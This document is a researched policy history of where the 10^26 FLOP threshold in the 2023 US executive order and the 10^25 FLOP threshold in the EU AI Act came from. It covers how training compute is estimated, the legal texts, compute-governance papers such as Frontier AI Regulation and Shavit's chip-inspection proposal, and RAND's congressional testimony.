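# Where the 10^26 and 10^25 Training-Compute Thresholds in US and EU AI Policy Came From

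## What the two thresholds require and how training compute is counted

A large AI model's training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications that specialised chips perform to train it. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). In December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission agreed on a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the US figure, for the EU's AI Act. The EU threshold still stands, but President Trump revoked the US order on returning to office.

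Section 4.2 of the order and Article 51 of the Act state these numbers without showing how they were derived. Officials had to decide to measure models by training compute, and they also had to pick a value. The reasons for the first choice need not be the reasons for the second.

### A total and a speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Biden's executive order defined it a little more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The AI Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, matches the order's word for word to the end of the sentence. Either the European drafters copied the American text or both took it from a common source. This applies only to the wording, since the thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The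 order also counted integer operations, which the European threshold leaves out.

Both thresholds are totals of computing operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip speed to the reading on its speedometer. A slow car can cover a long distance if it drives for long enough.

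Journalists have confused total operations with operations per second. In September 2024 an Associated Press story, which ran on ABC News as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, described the American threshold as "10 to the 26th floating-point operations per second" and as a number of "calculations each second". The story also quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, as saying that a model does its sums "ten trillion times or a hundred trillion times". If he meant the two thresholds, those figures are too small by a factor of a trillion, so a second "trillion" may have been left out before publication. PYMNTS, a payments news site, later made the per-second mistake with a European figure of 10^24. The mistake is easy to make because many writers use "FLOPS" as a plural, while engineers use the same letters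 for "per second".

Mistaking total operations for operations per second is a large error. A worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, as 989 trillion operations per second. A company would need about 100 billion of these chips to reach 10^26 operations *per second*, but 100,000 of them running at peak would perform a total of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

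### Estimating the total for a language model

For a language model the estimate needs two facts about the training run. One is P, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The total is then roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for a single token. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) explained the steps in a guide that the research group Epoch AI now hosts as *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. As the model processes a token, in what is called the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. It takes about twice as many operations, because at every layer the computer must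 calculate one set of gradients for the parameters and another to pass the error back to the previous layer. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter for each token. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the formula the "common approximation".

GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, makes a convenient example because OpenAI published both inputs. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) the company reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. So

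6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 3 × 10^23. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the same model at 3.14 × 10^23. The European line therefore equals about 32 GPT-3 training runs and the American one about 320. Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24 in the same table, stood at a quarter of the European line.

The Commission recommends the formula only for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so multiplying by the full parameter count would overstate the training compute.

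A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved in practice. In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The utilisation figure is the least certain input, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 30% for large language models when nobody has reported a figure, which would lower the estimate to about 4 × 10^23. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in providers' estimates. An error that size could decide whether the rules apply to a model near a threshold, but it is much smaller than the tenfold difference between the US and EU thresholds.

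Deciding which operations to count is harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. Section 4.2 of the executive order refers only to the computing power used in training, while EU legislators specified a cumulative total that includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

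The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply this to specific cases. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety testing does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. When a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique known as distillation, the compute used to train the parent is also excluded. This is a notable gap in a measure meant to track capability, because distillation passes on some of what the larger model can do. The 10^26 and 10^25 thresholds also do not measure compute in quite the same way.

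Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training begins. By then the company has chosen the size of the model and the amount of data, and has reserved the chips. Nobody can measure the model's dangerous abilities at that stage, because the model does not exist yet.

### The American order

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government compel companies to act for national defence. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing or showing an intent to develop "potential dual-use foundation models".

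The order defines such a model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition does not include a compute figure.

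The numbers come in section 4.2(b), and they come as a stopgap. It directed the Secretary, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. "Until such technical conditions are defined", the reporting duty applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
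- any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as the sequences of genes and proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines sit in a single data centre and networking of over 100 gigabits per second connects them.

The cluster threshold is the only one in the section expressed as a speed. A cluster running continuously at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations. The text doesn't show whether the drafters chose the two figures to match. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and GPT-3's training run would have exceeded it by a factor of three.

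Companies above the model thresholds had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it, physically and electronically, against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy can run) and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour. Until the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. Owners of large clusters had to report their locations and computing power.

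Section 4.2(a) required companies only to report, not to obtain a licence or halt a training run. Section 4.2(c) also used 10^26. It asked Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models. The threshold was provisional there too, but under 4.2(c) a model had to meet both the 10^26 condition and the cluster condition.

### The European presumption

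The AI Act instead uses its compute threshold to create a legal presumption. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the article's second paragraph, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is still capability, but above the threshold the developer has the burden of arguing that its model doesn't meet that test.

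Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it, which can happen before training ends. The provider may include with the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's architecture and training data. It will not accept the argument that safety measures have already dealt with the risk, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

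The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as carrying systemic risk. An annex to the Act sets out the criteria. The list begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation after six months.

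Like the American figure, 10^25 was meant to change over time. Article 51 empowers the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". Recital 111 refers to an "initial threshold" and describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and only "at the time of entry into force". The Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" as a moving standard, tied to whatever the best models can do, so a fixed threshold will stop matching that standard unless the Commission keeps updating it.

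Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents and keep both the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

The two thresholds were also aimed at different models. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 threshold was meant to "capture the most advanced models", and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models above it. The US threshold was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time, and about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The tenfold gap could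 therefore reflect whether officials wanted to cover existing models or only the next generation, rather than a disagreement about how dangerous a given amount of compute is.

### From 2018 to December 2023

- May 2018: OpenAI publishes "AI and Compute", which estimates the training compute of milestone AI systems by counting operations and by chip time.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, show that a language model's error falls in a regular way as compute, data and model size grow.
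- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, with the parameter and token counts used above.
- 20 January 2022: Sevilla and colleagues publish their guide to estimating training compute.
- 2022: Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* applies such estimates to the history of the field.
- 2023, before the order: researchers from RAND, an American policy research organisation, testify to Congress on AI.
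- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order with its 10^26 line.
- December 2023: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, with a line at 10^25.

### Research, advisers or convenience

The order of events fits more than one explanation, because the research came before the law in all of them. Three explanations are worth testing, and they can be true together, since one might explain the choice of compute and another the choice of 10^26.

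Perhaps the thresholds came from published research on compute governance, the study of how to oversee AI through chips and the computation done on them. The best evidence would be a paper published before the US executive order of 30 October 2023 that proposes 10^26 for a similar purpose or shows how to derive it. A paper that only recommends compute thresholds would help explain the choice of measure but not the value. This explanation would be less likely if earlier papers proposed other numbers, or if 10^26 was first published after the order.

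The research is likely to support training compute as a measure more strongly than it supports any particular threshold, because the curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted are smooth power laws, with no kink to mark where a model becomes dangerous. Some researchers have reported sudden jumps in particular skills, but the best-known case, GPT-3's arithmetic, came at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, some 5,000 times below the US threshold.

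Another possibility is that particular advisers gave officials the numbers. Dated testimony or a memo containing the figure would support this, as would accounts from people involved in the drafting. A match on 10^26 alone is weak evidence, because anyone choosing a power of ten has few options. Matches on unusual details, such as the separate threshold for biological data or the 100-gigabit networking condition, would be much stronger evidence. Evidence that officials had settled on the figure before they heard from the adviser would count against this explanation, as would several unconnected advisers proposing the same number. Since researchers also advise governments, the same person could appear under both explanations, so the question is whether officials got the number from published work or from a meeting.

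Officials may instead have wanted a line that was easy to check and chosen the nearest round number. Compute is objective and can be known in advance, and a high enough threshold spares universities and small firms. The Commission gave similar reasons for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It wrote that compute combines model size and data into a number that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", but conceded that it is an imperfect proxy. This is good evidence of how officials thought in 2025 but weaker evidence of what drafters had in mind in 2023. The provisional wording of both laws and the roundness of the figures also support this explanation, although researchers and advisers like powers of ten too, so the rounding may not have been the officials' own.

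A working paper linking 10^26 or 10^25 to measured capabilities or to a list of models would count against the view that the thresholds were chosen for convenience. The Commission gave a modest derivation for its 10^23 threshold. Officials published training-compute estimates for eight models of roughly a billion parameters, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. They explained that they had raised the threshold after a consultation because some of their earlier examples were academic models that no company would sell.

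## Published research on training compute before October 2023

The best candidate for a published source of the US threshold is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and 23 co-authors. It gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible legal threshold. Research over the previous five years had given officials good reasons to measure training compute, but very little of it proposed a specific threshold.

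### Compute as something to measure

Writers on AI policy in the 2010s usually mentioned computing power only to explain why machine learning had started to work. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) cited a 2016 White House report as an example. He thought these writers were missing a lot, because hardware also affects what AI does to society. He aimed to map those effects, not to propose a legal limit.

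Two months later, OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a blog post that researchers usually cite as "AI and Compute". It named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. It described the first two as hard to track and compute as "unusually quantifiable". The post argued that the compute used to train a single model, the quantity both laws later used, mattered more than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because training compute was the most likely of the three to track how powerful the best models were.

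"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, estimated the training compute of well-known systems and found a 300,000-fold rise between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. At that pace, compute doubled every 3.4 months. The estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is enough to show a trend but not to determine whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold. The analysis also listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train in 2017, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a ten-millionth of the US threshold of 10^26.

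OpenAI's only specific request to policymakers, added later to its 2018 post, was for more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming expensive. In 2020, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* cited the 2018 analysis as a reason to fund computing for universities.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report by OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and several dozen co-authors, examined how outsiders could check AI companies' claims about themselves. It recommended that at least one laboratory account for the compute used in a single project in great detail and publish what it learned, so that others could adopt the method. The report did not propose a compute threshold, though any threshold would require this kind of accounting.

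In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own permanent capacity to track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Reporting rules like those in the executive order serve a similar purpose, since they give officials information about what companies are building. The paper focused mainly on capabilities and effects and did not set a compute threshold.

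### Why scaling laws made compute look like a proxy for capability

To regulate by compute, officials had to believe that it says something about what a model can do. Scaling laws gave them grounds for that. On the curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a language model of well-chosen size has a loss L (its error at predicting the next token) that falls with training compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

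A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Repeated across several orders of magnitude, cuts of this size separated models that could barely write a coherent sentence from models that could write working code. Because the relationship held over such a wide range, a developer could predict the loss of a large model from the losses of a few small ones.

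Training compute is a better proxy for a model's capability than its number of parameters. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (C ≈ 6 × P × D), so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using roughly the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on most tests because it had processed more than four times as many tokens. A legal threshold based on parameter count could therefore have covered Gopher but not the more capable Chinchilla.

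Anderljung and colleagues relied on scaling laws, which predict a model's loss, but conceded in an appendix that loss was then an unreliable predictor of how a model would do on any one task. On some tasks larger models did worse for a while, and other skills appeared unexpectedly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in 2023 that many of these sudden jumps were a "mirage" caused by all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model zero until its answer is fully correct, even if it is gradually getting closer. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would have predicted the jump.

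Neither side of that dispute could give regulators a specific compute threshold. If Schaeffer is right, ability improves with compute as smoothly as loss does, so no particular amount of compute stands out. If Anderljung is right, there may be thresholds in ability, but nobody can predict how much compute it takes to reach them.

### How fast compute was growing and what it cost

In early 2022, Epoch AI's study of compute trends revised OpenAI's estimate of how fast training compute was growing. OpenAI had fitted its trend to 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues, using more systems and a decade of data, found that training compute had doubled about every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. The growth rate affects how soon models cross a fixed threshold. If a legal threshold were ten times above the largest existing model, models would reach it in about 11 months on OpenAI's trend and about 19 months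 on the newer one. The study recommended no threshold, but it gave officials a public record that anyone could use to check which past models a given number would have covered.

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, questioned whether the growth in training compute could last. Their paper, *AI and Compute*, took its title from OpenAI's post. They estimated that one petaflop/s-day (8.64 × 10^19 operations) cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices. They then extended OpenAI's trend, which implied a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, costing more than $450 million. By 2026, a single training run would have cost more than annual US GDP.

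A million petaflop/s-days is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, very close to the 10^26 threshold that the executive order set almost two years later. On the trend widely quoted in 2021, a 10^26 model should already have existed by then. But Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, used about 35 times less compute than the trend implied. When the order came out, 10^26 still looked like a threshold for the next generation of models only because growth in training compute had slowed.

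Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and on models for specific purposes. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, which needed only a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's chips. If they had been right about the timing of this change, a compute threshold would have been a poor guide to which models deserved attention. They advised the government to invest in talent and training, and to help researchers outside the big companies get access to large models. Their forecast that training compute would stop doubling every 3.4 months held up, but their expectation that scale would matter less was harder to square with GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months after their paper.

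### Shavit's inspectors and an early 10^25

In March 2023, research moved from measuring training compute to enforcing rules on it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) examined how a government could verify that nobody was secretly training a model in breach of agreed rules. He modelled his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check the saved copies against the record. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent hidden stockpiles.

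Shavit worked out how many chips the inspectors would have to visit. Suppose the world holds C chips, each capable of *a* operations a day, and somebody carries out a forbidden run of H operations within T days. The run needs at least H / (aT) chips, so a chip picked at random took part with a probability of at least H / (aTC). Some of those chips will not have saved an incriminating copy. If chips save one every ten days on average and the run lasts 30 days, about 95% of them will have. Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that a random chip is evidence. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors must sample about

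s = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − q) ≈ 2.3 / q

chips in each 30-day period.

Shavit projected that a Chinchilla-style model with 280 billion parameters would take 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the world has ten million chips about as fast as an H100, q for that run is roughly 1 in 2,750, and inspectors need about 77,000 samples a year. Shavit then assumed chips three times faster, so that a cheater would need only a third as many, and the number of samples rose to 232,000. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He concluded that an agency of about that size could monitor training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more.

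The European figure was in print, in a paper on AI regulation, nine months before EU negotiators agreed on it. This is weak evidence that they got it from the paper. Shavit used 10^25 in working out the cost of inspecting chips, and neither law set up such inspections. He got the figure by rounding the compute of one hypothetical model. His equations leave the threshold as a variable, H, and he wrote that governments should choose it by the capabilities that would result. He thought scaling laws could not yet predict those capabilities and left the choice of threshold to future research.

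The calculation does show one practical reason to prefer a higher threshold, which is that fewer inspections are needed because q rises in proportion to H. Shavit's table gives about 6,000 samples a year for a model of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 77,000 for the 10^25 model under the same assumptions.

### The 10^26 example in "Frontier AI Regulation"

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to oversee frontier AI, meaning highly capable general models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They proposed safety standards, a registration and reporting system that would let regulators see what companies were developing, and enforcement, possibly including licences. The reporting system is similar in purpose to the one the executive order created less than four months later. Their definition of frontier AI also resembles the order's definition of a "dual-use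 foundation model", since both cover broadly trained models that could cause serious harm.

Defining frontier AI by its dangerous abilities made the definition hard to write into law. In Appendix A, the authors wrote that a legal definition should cover only models that give good reason for suspicion, and that developers should be able to tell whether it applies before they build a model. A definition based on dangerous abilities meets the first requirement but not the second because, as they acknowledged, nobody had a rigorous way to predict such abilities before training. They listed some options but made no definite recommendation.

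Under the first option, a regulator could say that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The paper favors this kind of threshold because it is simple, objective and known in advance. Compute is also expensive, so a company that can afford to exceed the threshold can probably afford to comply with the rules.

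They also acknowledged two defects in the threshold. First, algorithms improve, so the same 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model each year, and models below the threshold will gradually become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by formula as new models do better on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. Second, a developer could openly release a model just below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until its total compute exceeded the threshold. For that case they suggested light rules on the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, which would be 10^25 or 10^24 operations if the threshold were 10^26. Neither law adopted the formula, although both let officials change the number.

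Instead of setting a fixed number, regulators could exempt every model that they expect to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. This would keep up with progress, but someone would have to judge whether a new model is weaker than an old one. A model trained with less compute might still be more capable because of a better algorithm or better data. The authors thought such comparisons would be difficult, and that regulators might need commercially sensitive information to make them.

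The figure appears a second time as a threshold for exemption. Since any definition would probably catch too many models, the authors suggested clear exemptions, for example for models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", so that universities and small firms need not wonder whether the rules apply to them. They estimated in a footnote that training at that level would cost "nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone". At Lohn and Musser's cloud price, it would cost about $520 million. Both sums are far beyond a university's budget, so a somewhat lower threshold would have protected academics nearly as well.

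The two roles correspond loosely to the two policies. The executive order's interim rule for general models works like the exemption. The EU's presumption works more like the first role, since falling below 10^25 does not guarantee a model an exemption.

"Frontier AI Regulation" does not explain why it suggests 10^26 rather than 10^25. The closest it comes to a reason is its statement that no broadly capable model to date seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March and which its authors apparently did not consider dangerous enough, while a threshold of 10^26 would not. That may be why they chose the higher figure, but this is an inference, and their use of "for example" and "say" suggests they had not settled on a number. Unlike the executive order, Appendix A has no lower threshold for models trained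 on biological data and no threshold for computing clusters.

### Whether the July text had the number

The current text of *Frontier AI Regulation* dates from November 2023, after Biden signed the order. If the authors added 10^26 in that revision, they would have been following the order, and the paper would be no evidence of where the number came from.

Judging by the wording of Appendix A, the 10^26 figure was probably already in the July text, though only a dated copy from July can prove it. The appendix presents a compute threshold as a hypothetical option and discusses its advantages as though nobody had tried one. It does not mention that the US government had just adopted the same figure for the same kind of model. Anyone adding the figure in November would have had good reason to cite the US order, which would have been the strongest support available.

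Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, named 10^26 in testimony to Congress on 22 June, two weeks before the paper came out, so the paper is not the earliest source even if it is dated to July. Anderljung and colleagues may have taken the number from the same discussions as Matheny, or each may have rounded to it independently.

### Researchers and companies on one author list

The first explanation for the thresholds, that they came from research, sounds like an alternative to industry influence. The author list of *Frontier AI Regulation* makes the two hard to separate. Its 24 authors included:

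- from AI companies, Brundage, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Sara Hooker of Cohere's research laboratory;
- from universities, among others, Shahar Avin of Cambridge, Gillian Hadfield and Noam Kolt of Toronto, and Shavit of Harvard;
- from policy institutes, Anderljung and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience;
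- two lawyers from Akin Gump, an American law firm.

Other published research on training compute also had ties to AI developers, so an official who read only that literature would still have read a good deal of work by people in the industry. OpenAI staff made the original case for counting training compute in 2018. Brundage was at OpenAI when he led the 2020 report, and Clark had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, another AI developer, by the time he wrote with Whittlestone. Lohn and Musser, who worked at a university, thanked Girish Sastry of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the scaling-law paper, for comments.

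The paper's company affiliations alone do not show whether commercial interests affected the choice of 10^26. Authors do not commit their employers to what they write, and the paper proposed licensing and outside scrutiny that would have cost those employers money. It also warned that rules relying on private expertise could end up favouring industry. On the other hand, a threshold above every known model suited the leading developers in the short run, since it would have covered none of their existing products. Evidence about who suggested the number would be more informative.

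### Papers that came after the order

Much of the best-known writing in favour of compute thresholds was published too late to have influenced either number. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the field's standard overview, appeared on 14 February 2024, three and a half months after the US executive order and two months after the EU deal. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's defence of training-compute thresholds also dates from 2024. These papers may make good arguments for keeping a threshold, but they cannot be the reason officials chose 10^26 in 2023.

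The earlier papers were much more tentative about the number than later papers can make them seem. This is easy to miss, partly because some of the same people wrote both. Six of the 19 people who wrote the 2024 overview had also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Heim had helped build the 2022 compute dataset.

A paper published after the October 2023 order could still have influenced it through an earlier draft or a conversation. In March 2023, Shavit cited work by Sastry and colleagues as "concurrent" with his own, and described it as an account of why compute is a useful lever for governance, with an overview of policy options. So at least part of the argument published in 2024 was in preparation, and known to other researchers, seven months before the order. Sastry and colleagues could have shared it with officials in that time.

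## RAND's testimony to Congress compared with the text of the executive order

Two witnesses from RAND, the policy research organisation, cited the 10^26 figure to Congress before President Biden signed the order. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, gave it to a House committee in June 2023 as an example of the size of training run that companies should have to report. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave it to a Senate subcommittee in September. Both had worked at the White House, on the National Security Council and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, before joining RAND. Their written statements are a few pages each, short enough to compare with the order clause by clause.

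### From tracking hardware to a number

In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, his testimony to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, Matheny (2023) made eight recommendations but did not propose a compute threshold. He wanted officials to class the high-performance computers used for AI as critical infrastructure and to consider tracking where they go and how their owners use them. He also suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI, without saying what it should cover.

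Matheny gave numbers six weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a written statement for a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April. He proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, more than 10^27 "bit operations" for a training run and more than 100 billion parameters for a model.

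Matheny did not define a bit operation. If he meant the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, 10^27 bit operations would equal 6.25 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, or 1.25 × 10^26 on 8-bit numbers. Both round to 10^26. He might instead have meant the one-bit steps inside each multiplication. A pair of 16-bit integers takes 256 of them, so 10^27 would be only about 4 × 10^24 multiplications. The first reading seems more likely, because it makes the April figure agree with the 10^26 that Matheny used in June, when he left his other two examples unchanged. If so, RAND's figure dates from mid-April, nearly three months before "Frontier AI Regulation" came out.

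In his spoken testimony at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny left out the number and said that companies should report clusters, runs and models "above a certain size". When Senator Joe Manchin, the subcommittee's chairman, asked how to avoid repeating Congress's mistakes with the internet, Matheny went further and called for a licensing regime that would cover models and the amount of compute that goes into them. Manchin then asked the witnesses to send written ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days. Any paper that Matheny sent in reply would date from about the time his example changed from 10^27 bit operations to 10^26 operations, so it would be a good place to look for an explanation.

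In a 22 June statement to the House science committee, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) again proposed that companies report clusters, training runs and models, giving 1,000 chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters as the respective examples. He no longer mentioned the Defense Production Act. He told the committee that his five recommendations lay within its jurisdiction, which may be why he left the statute out.

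Matheny's three examples correspond to very different amounts of compute. GPT-3 would have exceeded the parameter threshold in 2020, although its training compute was about 300 times below 10^26. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. A company could therefore have had to report its model or cluster while its training runs were still far below that threshold. The examples look like rough illustrations of "large" that were chosen separately. If RAND had derived all three from a single estimate of when models become dangerous, they would probably be closer together.

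### The reasons that RAND's witnesses gave

*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the House Science Committee's printed record of the June hearing, includes Matheny's opening remarks and written statement. He mentions "10 to the 26th operations" in the remarks but gives no reason for the figure in either. The record also lists eleven pages of his written answers to members' questions, which could have included a question about where the number came from.

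Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, asked Matheny whether regulators should concentrate on particular uses of AI, as the Department of Transportation can do with self-driving cars. Matheny answered that with large foundation models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so testing the model was essential. His answer supports a trigger that applies before anyone knows what a model will do, such as training compute, but it gives no reason to choose 10^26 over any other value.

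As an alternative to compute, Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics at Harvard, suggested that day that the number of people using a product might determine when a licence was needed, so that students could go on experimenting freely. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, found the idea of licensing "very daunting" and leaned towards registration, which would let the government see what companies were doing without having to approve it. The order that Biden signed four months later was closer to registration than to the licensing that Matheny had recommended to Manchin.

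RAND came closest to giving a reason for the 10^26 figure on 19 September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed security duties for developers of frontier models and wrote that the threshold "could be" 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". That comparison fits the public estimate for GPT-4, which was about a fifth of 10^26. The comparison seems to have mattered more to him than the number, because in the hearing transcript, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2023), he left out 10^26 and told the senators only that the threshold could be several times larger than any system "made today".

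A threshold set above every existing model has no particular connection to the point at which models become dangerous. Alstott wrote that existing models could already help terrorists or other private groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. If so, the danger had begun well below 10^26, and the security duties he proposed would not have applied to the models that already posed it. He may have thought that the risk from current models was tolerable and that the next generation's would not be, but he didn't make that argument.

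When Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, asked about biological risk, Alstott told her that RAND was still working out how large the risk was. It was still running an experiment that compared how teams with and without access to current AI systems planned a biological weapon. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testifying beside him, doubted that chatbots changed much. He said that the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. Neither witness connected a capability to an amount of compute.

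Alstott did not say 10^26 aloud at the hearing, and no senator asked him about it. The contents page of the Senate Homeland Security Committee record lists no written answers submitted after the hearing.

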